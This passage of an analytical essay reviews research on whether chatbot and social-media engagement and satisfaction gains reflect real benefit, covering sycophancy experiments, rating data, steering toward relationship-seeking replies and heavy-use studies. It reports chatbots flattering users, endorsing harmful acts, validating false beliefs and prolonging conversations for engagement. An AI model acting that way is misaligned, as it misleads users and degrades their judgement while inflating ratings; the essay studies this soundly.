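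Suppose a student would need to be paid $50 to leave a platform for a month while her friends stay, but would pay $20 for it to disappear for everybody. Researchers using the usual method would conclude that she gains $50 a month from the platform, even though she is $20 worse off than she would be if it didn't exist. She is right to keep using it, because leaving alone would make things worse for her.

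Bursztyn and colleagues found that, by the standard measure, the two social media platforms they studied made students better off. The effect became negative once they included the harm to people who don't use the platforms. Some active users preferred that the platform not exist.

This is a serious problem for inferring a benefit from people's choices, and more information or willpower wouldn't solve it. A platform could raise its return rate by making life harder for those who stay away. The students' choices would still show that each of them was better off returning than being the only one to leave, but not that the change had made anyone better off. The result comes from college students and two platforms where young people meet, so it may not hold for older users or for services that people mostly use alone.

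### What Twitter ranked highly and what users wanted

Experiments in which people cut down on social media test the effects of total use. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of choosing content, which is closer to comparing two versions of a chatbot.

Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. With a browser extension, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for each person, largely by predicting what that person would reply to, share or linger over. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

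Twitter's own A/B tests had already shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one, but participants in the study liked the algorithm's choices only slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose also expressed much more anger, and participants felt angrier after reading them.

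Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test whether their rankings keep users coming back, and people should come back to what makes them feel good. People did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets, with the ones the person had said they wanted at the top. It contained less anger and hostility between political camps than the algorithm's selection. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed included fewer tweets from that side.

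Ranking posts by people's stated wishes instead of their clicks would not necessarily give them a more accurate picture of the world. Participants asked to see less of what made them angry, but also less of what challenged them. But the researchers had only twenty tweets to choose from, so they couldn't offer many civil tweets from opponents, which participants might have welcomed.

The study measured whether people wanted to see something, not whether seeing it was good for them. It also captured each feed at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Still, in the category where the algorithm chose the angriest content, the study found a clear gap between use and approval that an average over all content would have hidden.

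### Small effects and large valuations

One can object that the harm in these experiments is too small to matter. Leaving Facebook produced a modest gain of 0.09 standard deviations, and when Allcott and colleagues later had people deactivate Facebook or Instagram for five additional weeks, the gain was about 0.05. In the digital-addiction experiment, people who cut their use by almost an hour a day improved by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness and life satisfaction didn't change significantly. People who could set limits on their use improved by 0.04, which may be chance.

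People who lost almost an hour of social media use a day were no worse off on these measures. If that time had been worth much to them, we would expect at least a small decline, so these results don't support counting it as a benefit. They also don't support the view that social media makes most adults miserable. Judged by subjective well-being, an engagement gain of this kind would have a k near zero or slightly below.

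The brief cites estimates that a single platform creates between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus in the United States. It puts the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year nationally. At 48 unwanted minutes a day, the loss is about 28 cents per unwanted hour. People can therefore spend more time on a platform than they want to and still be better off with it than without it.

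The large valuations and the small gains from leaving are hard to reconcile. People may have asked for too much money to leave because they couldn't imagine life without the platform, which fits the lower valuations after a month away from Facebook. They may also have wanted compensation for being left out, as the students' answers suggest. Or the well-being surveys may have missed things that people reasonably care about. Those who left Facebook knew less about the news, and a person can value being informed even if it doesn't make her happier. Probably all three explanations are partly right, and none of the studies shows how much each contributes.

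The experiments were also short. A month without Facebook can't show whether people would eventually rebuild friendships offline or come to miss the ones they had online. The participants left while their friends stayed, so they were left out and gained none of the benefits of everyone leaving together. Short videos have also become far more common since the digital-addiction experiment in 2020, and the brief suggests they may be among the most engaging features of social media.

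### From feeds to chatbots

The main lesson of the two-self model also applies to chatbots, since messages per conversation can rise for good or bad reasons. Ending every reply with an offer of further help probably makes a chatbot more moreish, because the user can answer "yes" without thinking about whether she wants to go on. OpenAI's Model Behavior team had complained that HH tried too hard to keep conversations going.

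The social media figures don't carry over to chatbots. A feed supplies the next item automatically, but a chatbot user usually has to think of something to write, which gives her more chances to stop. Many people also use chatbots for work. A programmer has a reason to leave once her program runs, so poor self-control may cause well below 31 per cent of her use. The share could be higher for someone who talks to a chatbot every night because she can't sleep.

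Network effects are also weaker for chatbots than for social media. Somebody who stops using ChatGPT doesn't miss her friends' messages, so the price she would demand for giving it up should include less compensation for being left out. In this respect, the high values people put on AI tools are more credible than the values they put on Instagram. Competition may create some similar pressure. A student might use a chatbot only because her classmates do and the teacher grades them against each other. But that would explain why she uses AI at all, not why she prefers a flattering version.

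A social media company mostly chooses among other people's posts. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, so it can fit its praise to that person's plans and worries in a way that a post for thousands of readers rarely does. Because the chatbot writes the reply, flattery is also easier to remove. Twitter can only show or leave out an angry tweet that contains useful news, whereas a chatbot can give Marta the same information about umbrella prices with or without calling her plan brilliant.

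Users can steer a chatbot more easily than a feed because they can tell it what they want. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations by validating the user's feelings while delaying her progress. A user who notices this can ask for more challenge, much as she might press a button to show disinterest. But Shirali assumes that users know how much each kind of content is worth to them. Someone who thinks the validation is helping her has no reason to ask for anything else.

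The same assumption limits what the experiments on self-control can show about flattery. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's system 2 may lose control of a visit, but the user still knows what the visit is worth. Suppose she believes each reply is worth 3, but it is worth only 0.5 because the advice is bad. Keep W at 1, q at 0.8 and p at zero. She expects a net gain of 10 from each visit but loses 2.5. Because she has perfect self-control, she wouldn't pay for a time limit, and she would say in a survey that she stayed exactly as long as she intended.

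Unlike the user in the table, she keeps visiting after her visits stop being worthwhile, because she doesn't know that they have. A company that offered time limits after a flattering update could find out whether people had trouble stopping. To learn whether the praise had misled them, it would have to check the advice or track what happened to the people who took it.

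## How much of a satisfaction gain is flattery

Researchers can measure how much users reward flattery by giving some people a flattering chatbot and others a critical one, then comparing the ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this in three experiments with 2,405 people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, instead examined which real conversations users had rated well.

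Both build on earlier work about training. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 paper, also led by Sharma, on models' tendency to give replies that users rate favourably rather than true ones. Early tests of sycophancy mostly used claims that anyone can check, such as a user saying that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, where a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. This is harder to check, and it can happen even when the model contradicts the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", a model can flatter them by disagreeing and saying they did what was right for them.

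### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of messages. One had 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had also answered. Another had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the forum's verdict was that they had. The third had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. A language model then sorted the replies, which gave each model an endorsement rate:

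endorsement rate = replies endorsing the action / (replies endorsing it + replies rejecting it)

For the advice requests, humans affirmed the user 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with the Reddit posters in 51 per cent of cases and endorsed the harmful acts in 47 per cent. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* says the study's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49 per cent more often than humans do, covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts. That figure appears to be an average of the two gaps in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero.

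The rates leave out the majority of replies, which took no explicit position. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies counted. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same research, also reports explicit endorsements as a share of all replies. On that measure, most models still endorsed the advice seekers more often than people did, but two did so less often. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

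### What flattery did to people and to their ratings

In two of the experiments, each participant imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes. Reddit readers had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a version rewritten to agree with the readers. One experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

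In the third experiment, 800 people chatted with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their lives. Each person was randomly assigned a version with hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the estimated effect of getting the supportive version, in points on roughly seven-point scales.

| What participants reported | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict |
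|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

After discussing their own conflict with the supportive model, people felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated its replies 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote to the other person. About 75 per cent of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the supportive one. One possible reason is that the supportive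 replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

If a company had run the live chat as an A/B test, it would have seen higher ratings and possibly more return visits, but it would not have recorded the drop in people's intention to apologize.

In the experiment that varied the source, participants who thought a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who thought the same text came from an AI. But the reply changed both groups' views of the dispute just as much. So a company can't use a modest rating as evidence that a reply had little effect on the user.

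Most of the rating did not come from flattery. Agreement raised it by 0.46 points, or 9 per cent, which implies that the critical model scored about 5 out of 7. People rated that model fairly well even though it had spent eight rounds treating their behaviour as unacceptable. Still, a gain of about half a point can be enough to decide which version a company releases.

The half point is also an uncertain measure of the reward for flattery, because the flattering model was compared with a critical one. For the live chat, the researchers asked for conflicts in which either side might have had a point. Nobody knew who was at fault, so the critical model must sometimes have blamed people unfairly, and part of the gap in ratings may be a reasonable penalty for that. A neutral model would have made a useful third group, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval.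 The experiments also recorded people's intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone returned to the model or apologised.

The supportive model resembled real products. Cheng and colleagues report that the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversation histories, endorsed users at rates close to those of the supportive model. This makes the experiment more realistic, but it also means that a typical update starts from a model that already agrees a great deal. Making such a model more agreeable is a smaller change than going from disapproval to approval, so it may also raise ratings less.

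### Whether users could tell

Stanford University concludes that participants couldn't tell when a model was being overly agreeable, because they called both types of AI objective "at the same rate". A higher rating is therefore weaker evidence of a reply's quality than it would be if people recognised flattery and discounted it.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The analysis relied on participants' short written impressions rather than on comparisons of the two models or ratings of their objectivity. A language model checked whether each comment described the AI as objective, fair or unbiased. Such descriptions appeared in 7 per cent of comments on the supportive version and 8 per cent of comments on the critical one, a difference that chance could explain. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and note that it misses anyone who thought the AI was objective but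 didn't say so. It therefore doesn't show whether most participants considered the AI objective.

The trust scores are better evidence. Participants rated their trust in the model's integrity, including whether it was truthful and genuine, and in its competence, including whether it was capable and dependable. Someone who enjoyed the support but thought it was insincere should have given lower scores for integrity. On average, participants gave the supportive model higher scores for both. They apparently took its agreement as a sign that it was honest and competent.

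This weakens ratings as evidence where a company would most like to rely on them. A company might try to filter out the effect of flattery by asking users how accurate a reply was instead of whether they liked it. But if users believe a reply partly because it supports them, the flattering version will also score better on accuracy. Rewording the question can't fix this, because the users are mistaken about how accurate the reply is.

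The wording of the replies may have made the flattery harder to spot. According to Stanford University, the models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this was "unconventional" but seemed to come from a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, thinks users know that chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

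### Approval in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied how often conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, risk leaving people less in control of their own lives. The three kinds of risk they defined were that the user comes to believe something false, hands over a moral judgement to the AI, or lets it make a personal decision or take an action that may not reflect the user's values. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without people reading the transcripts.

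Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

The researchers studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each kind of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall.

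Approval varied among conversations with signs that the risk had become real. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more approval than average. Some had told the chatbot that it had opened their eyes, and some had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of their new beliefs. Most of them showed no regret. Approval was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs. In one group of conversations, users had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and then complained that "it wasn't me".

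Satisfaction ratings, like surveys about regret, reflect only the harm people have noticed. Someone who sends a cruel message and gets blocked soon notices the harm, but someone whom the chatbot has wrongly convinced that colleagues are plotting against them may be grateful to it.

But part of the split comes from how the researchers identified these cases. They could tell that an action had gone against a user's values mainly because the user said so, which means many of these conversations were flagged because the user was unhappy. Thanking the chatbot for a revelation counted as a sign of a false belief, and grateful people tend to give good ratings. Neither group includes people who adopted a false belief and quietly stopped using Claude, or who regretted a message but never mentioned it.

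Only part of the study concerns flattery. The risk of false beliefs came most commonly from the AI validating what the user already thought, often in emphatic language, and rarely from outright invention. The risk to people's actions came mostly from the AI writing complete scripts for them, such as a break-up message ready to send. A user may like such a script because it saves effort or settles a difficult decision, without feeling flattered. The above-average approval for these conversations is a reason to distrust ratings, but it doesn't measure how much people reward praise.

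The comparison is also observational, since nobody assigned users to a flattering or a candid Claude. The people in risky conversations may be more generous raters, or may have wanted reassurance that they would have appreciated from any chatbot. Many thumbs down in other conversations may come from plain failures, such as broken code, which would lower the average regardless of flattery. Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across subjects, which makes this explanation less likely. They also note that each rating covered a whole conversation, and that they couldn't know how the same user would have rated a more candid reply.

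Fewer than 10 per cent of the rated conversations were flagged as having a moderate or severe risk, which limits how much they could affect a company's overall score. If 5 per cent were flagged and their approval rate were 10 points above that of the rest, they would raise the overall rate by only half a point. However, the researchers classed ordinary sycophancy, such as failing to correct a minor error, as a mild risk and left it out of this comparison. Everyday flattery could therefore contribute more to ratings than the serious cases do.

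### Whether the reward reaches the model

High approval for flattery matters more if training rewards chatbots for it. Companies often use people's choices between replies to train a preference model, which predicts the reply people would like better, and then use its scores as rewards in training the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

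The researchers generated 3,600 conversations designed to get a chatbot to confirm a doubtful belief or make a personal decision for the user, and kept the 360 that worked best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then drew batches of these replies and selected the one the preference model scored highest in each batch. If the preference model gives risky replies higher scores, they should be selected more often as the batches grow, because the selection then depends more on its scores.

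The share of risky replies among those the preference model favored neither rose nor fell substantially. In these conversations, this preference model showed no sign of the strong push toward risky replies that users' raw ratings might suggest. But it didn't discourage them either, so it would have done little to stop a model that already wrote them. The conversations were artificial, and the language model that graded the replies sometimes gave similar ones different labels, which could hide a modest effect.

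OpenAI blamed thumbs ratings for part of the trouble with GPT-4o. This result doesn't contradict that account, because rewarding predicted thumbs directly is different from rewarding the scores of a preference model trained with honesty in mind. How much flattery gets into a model, and so into the next round of ratings, depends on choices such as which signal the company rewards.

### Users who notice

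Many people recognise flattery, and some can't stand it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

The quoted users detected flattery in several ways. Some noticed stock praise, such as being told that a routine technical question was beautiful. Others asked the same question twice with a different slant to see whether the answer changed, or compared ChatGPT's opinion with another chatbot's. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately gave it weak business ideas and found that it supported them all.

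Users who noticed the flattery wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, skipped over the compliments, moved to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with it. Custom instructions for reducing flattery came up in about 8 per cent of the discussion. A chatbot company would record some of these reactions as lower ratings or lost users, so flattery can hurt its metrics as well as help them.

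Opinion on the forum was mixed, though. About 9.5 per cent of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and related behaviour, and about 10 per cent was positive. Several people credited ChatGPT's validation with helping them through a crisis. Noshin and colleagues got these figures by counting keywords, a crude way to measure sentiment. The figures also come from one forum, in threads chosen because they mentioned flattery, so they don't measure what share of all users notice or mind it.

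The Reddit evidence is compatible with the experiments. The entrepreneur and the user who asked about the soggy cereal cafe already knew that the ideas were weak, whereas participants in the live chat had no independent judgment of their quarrel to compare with the AI's.

*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), which draws on the same Reddit data, describes a user who fell between these positions. ChatGPT had told this person that a colleague had been disrespectful and that it was brave to raise the matter. The user later concluded that they had been reading too much into things and that following the advice would have escalated an imaginary conflict. If they had been able to give the conversation a thumbs-up, their vote would probably have depended on whether they cast it before or after changing their mind.

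People who see through the flattery may also keep coming back. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used interviews and, for some participants, a four-week diary to study 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Participants worried about one-sided validation and becoming dependent, but some continued because therapy was too expensive or they had nobody else to talk to. Their return visits don't show that they had been fooled or that they liked being flattered. The study had too few participants, all already regular users, to establish how common this is, but it shows that flattery may account for a different share of a gain in return visits than of a gain in ratings.

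These reactions also affect which kinds of flattery remain. Obvious praise irritates some users and lowers their approval of the company, but users may not notice when a model quietly takes their side of a story. If a company trained on ratings and fixed only what users complained about, its model could stop praising users extravagantly but still tell them that their sister was at fault in an argument. Its ratings might then rise because the flattery was harder to notice.

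### Warmth without agreement

A reply can be friendly without being flattering. One of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues tested this by varying verdict and tone separately. Some participants were told they were in the right and others that they were in the wrong, in language that was either neutral or as warm and informal as a close friend's.

The verdict had all the effects in the first column of the table. Warmth had no significant effect on how right participants felt, whether they wanted to repair the relationship, how good they thought the reply was or whether they would use the AI again. It significantly affected only trust in the AI's integrity, which agreement raised less when the tone was warm. This suggests that a friendly tone accounts for little of the extra approval in these experiments, and that removing it would do little to protect people's judgement. However, participants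 read only one reply each, and a pleasant manner may matter more to users over months.

Warmth and agreement are harder to separate in training. Vecchione and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher that training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them substantially more likely to write sycophantic replies, especially when users reveal that they are vulnerable. The two results are compatible, because in the experiment the researchers changed the tone while keeping the verdict fixed, whereas training a model to be warmer can change its verdicts too. A company can therefore aim for a chatbot that is both kind and candid, but it shouldn't assume that making it kinder will leave it candid.

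The company could check for a loss of honesty by asking the old and new versions the same questions with known answers. For personal advice, the Reddit posts offer a rough benchmark. The models tested by Cheng and colleagues contradicted the readers' verdict in 51 per cent of cases on average. If an old version did so in 51 per cent of cases and a warmer successor in 60 per cent, the honesty loss on this test would be nine percentage points. That figure would depend on the readers' judgement, which may reflect the norms of one mostly American community, so the company would also want to ask factual questions.

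### The share of a gain

In the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers changed whether the reply agreed with the user and kept most other things fixed. Essentially the whole difference in ratings therefore came from agreement rather than disapproval. An actual update, like HH, changes other things too, so flattery may explain only some of the gain. A simple formula shows what one would have to know:

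share of the gain due to flattery = w × s × d / R

Here w is the share of rated conversations that give the chatbot an opening to flatter, such as those about a quarrel or a business plan, and s is the increase in the share of flattering replies within those conversations. d is the extra rating a flattering reply gets over a candid one, and R is the update's total gain in average rating.

The experiments give an estimate only for d. This example sets d at 0.46 points, the estimate from the live chat, and assumes that an update makes flattering replies 20 percentage points more common and raises the average rating by 0.05 points. The last column halves d because a tactful candid reply might lose less approval than the disapproving replies in the experiment did.

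| Conversations open to flattery | Share of the gain if d is 0.46 | Share of the gain if d is 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 30% | 55% | 28% |
| 60% | 110% | 55% |

A share above 100 per cent would mean that the rest of the update had made the chatbot less popular and that flattery had hidden this. Every figure except the 0.46 is invented but plausible, and with such figures the share could be almost anything. A coding assistant would probably be near the top of the table and a companion app near the bottom. The same company could get different shares for two successive updates, because d is an average over people who enjoy the praise, people who believe it and people who find it annoying, and the size of each group depends on how subtle the flattery is. These studies show that flattery can raise ratings, but they don't provide a percentage that a company could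 deduct from its own gain.

The company could measure how much of an update's satisfaction gain comes from flattery by adding a third group to its A/B test, which would get the new version with further training to be candid. Suppose 70 per cent of ratings are positive for the old version, 73 per cent for the new one and 71 per cent for the candid variant. Flattery would account for two of the three points. The candid variant would have to be as friendly and capable as the new version. Noshin and colleagues observed that users also complain when ChatGPT is cold, so a blunt variant would make flattery's contribution look too large. Whether the company should deduct those two points in full depends on whether users' pleasure in flattery is worth something to them.

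## Whether continued use makes users better off

The experiments on flattery recorded what people thought of a chatbot minutes after using it. Finding out whether people who keep coming back are better off takes weeks or months, and several research groups have now followed users for that long. Most compared one style of chatbot with another, and very few compared using a chatbot with not using one.

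### Reliance, dependence, wanting and liking

Retention figures do not distinguish reliance from dependence. A driver who opens a map every morning relies on it. She would get lost without it, but each use gets her where she is going, and she would switch to another map if this one became inaccurate. Dependence is continued or growing use, out of need or habit, that no longer brings a matching benefit. A man who began talking to a chatbot at night because it calmed him depends on it if he still does so every night although it no longer calms him.

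Reliance can also have drawbacks. A driver who relies on a map may gradually lose her sense of direction, but this hardly matters while she has the map. Someone who takes every quarrel with her sister to a chatbot may get worse at talking to her sister, which the chatbot can't do for her.

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a person can pursue something more and more while enjoying it less. In severe cases, such as drug addiction or compulsive gambling, this destroys health and livelihoods. More often it takes time away from sleep, exercise or friends. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction between wanting and liking to chatbots in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

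Retention can rise while users' enjoyment falls, because return visits mostly reflect wanting to use a chatbot, while thumbs-up ratings mostly reflect liking it. This pattern is a warning sign of dependence, but not proof. A student may find her language tutor more tedious each week and still be right to go back because she is learning.

### Setting how hard a chatbot tries to be a friend

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how much a model's replies encourage a relationship with the user while changing as little else as possible. They had language models write thousands of example conversations, each with two possible replies. One reply encouraged a relationship through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience or personal disclosures, and the other was written to avoid this.

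From these pairs they trained a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another such list that researchers add while the model is running:

steered representation = original representation + λ × steering vector

A positive λ makes the model more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes it cold and formal. The researchers set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They steered the model this way instead of using a written instruction, which would have been simpler, because participants could have overridden an instruction by asking the model to act more like a tool. In simulations, such requests barely changed the steered model. In a calibration study, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed more relationship-seeking as λ rose and remained about as coherent.

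The friendlier settings were also more flattering. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9 per cent at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of λ. The results therefore reflect the combined effects of warmth and flattery, which also occur together in many real products. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at a λ of about 0.28.

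For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults who resembled the national population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned the topic (emotional and personal matters or UK policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

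### What changed over four weeks

The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking model (λ above zero) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below zero).

| Outcome | Difference | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness, first session | +11 | 0 to 100 |
| Engagingness, twentieth session | +4 | 0 to 100 |
| Helpfulness, whole month | +0.2, may be chance | 0 to 100 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | 0 to 100 |
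| Feeling understood | +10.3 | 0 to 100 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | 0 to 100 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 | Standard deviations |
| Social health after the month | +0.04, may be chance | Standard deviations |

People rated the relationship-seeking models as more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but the gap narrowed over time. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. At that pace, the gap would still have been about 8 points after ten sessions, when a two-week A/B test would have ended. People found the model most engaging at a λ of 0.5 and less engaging at the friendlier setting of 1.

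Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by separation distress, the sadness participants felt at the end of each week's conversations. It rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the models, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks went by, most of all by the relationship-seeking models. That decline doesn't fit a comparison with good friendship, although attachment between friends also deepens as novelty fades.

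The evidence of growing attachment is weak in places. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, and people can be sorry that something is ending without having craved it. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their model, but on average participants with relationship-seeking models were no more likely to do so than those with relationship-avoiding ones.

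Emotional health combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being, and social health covered loneliness and contact with other people. The uncertainty range was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations for the emotional health estimate and −0.02 to 0.10 for the social health estimate. Based on this trial, a large average benefit or harm from the friendlier models is very unlikely, but a small social gain is possible.

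Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen for each person. Both rose for 45 per cent of people and both fell for 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23 per cent wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming.

For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed this pattern. The reported odds imply rates of roughly 25 per cent and 21 per cent. The figure was one in 11 when the relationship-seeking model also discussed emotional subjects and the relationship-avoiding model discussed politics. "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, because a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness were enough to qualify, and about a fifth of people with the cold, formal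 relationship-avoiding models qualified too. The difference between the groups is better evidence than the total number of cases, because people in both groups knew that the study was about to end.

### What chance decided in these trials

Kirk and colleagues randomised the model's friendliness, the subject and the memory, but they did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single session. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday may differ from people who sign up for only one session.

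This weakens two of the findings. People in the month-long study had about twice the odds of saying goodbye, which might reflect attachment or who signed up. After a month, people who discussed politics had slightly better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who discussed their feelings had about the same. The randomised comparison shows only that emotional conversations left people 0.06 standard deviations worse off than political ones. The comparison with the single-session group suggests that people who discussed their feelings missed out on a gain rather than came to harm.

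The participants also did not choose whether to return, because the researchers paid them for every session, so the trial could not measure retention. It shows that a friendlier model can make people want more of it without improving their average health, but it does not show how often they would have acted on that desire.

### The heaviest users in the OpenAI and MIT studies

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with no upper limit. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen subjects.

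Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Those who used it longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw other people less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and compulsive use. This held after the researchers controlled for people's scores at the start.

The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), surveyed more than 4,000 users and used software to search over 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. OpenAI and MIT's joint summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), warns that platform-wide averages may hide effects on this group.

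The summary also describes the link with heavy use as not causal. Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the subject, but not how long participants used the chatbot. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week of the study, and he becomes lonelier, stops going out and talks to ChatGPT for half an hour a night. His scores at the start can't account for this because the break-up came later. He would add to the correlation between heavy use and loneliness even if the conversations did him good. Heavy use may also cause loneliness, even in someone who started using ChatGPT heavily because he was lonely.

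One randomised result is some evidence against the idea that time spent using a chatbot is harmful in itself. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40 per cent more than the 4.4 minutes for people with text, yet the summary reports no worse outcomes with the engaging voice. But the difference was under two minutes a day, and hearing a voice may have benefits that offset a small harm.

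The heaviest users' results are therefore a good reason to look for harm among people who return more often because of an update, but they can't show how much of any harm the update caused.

### Acting on the chatbot's advice

Someone who counts retention as a benefit might argue that people come back for advice because it works. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of such advice on 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

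Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. Among people with the most serious problems, 62 per cent had followed it. But the people who had discussed a problem had no better well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation their well-being was slightly worse, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby.

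Participants who followed the advice felt better than those who ignored it, but the same gap appeared among people who had discussed hobbies. A company could easily mistake the gap for proof that the advice worked. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

The trial's result undermines the assumption that if people act on a chatbot's advice, it improves their lives. But the trial can't show that talking to a chatbot is useless, since both groups talked to one. Each person also had only one session, and a general well-being score might not change when someone updates their CV. The advice was also safer than usual, because the researchers' software replaced any reply it judged harmful.

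### Three weeks of flattery

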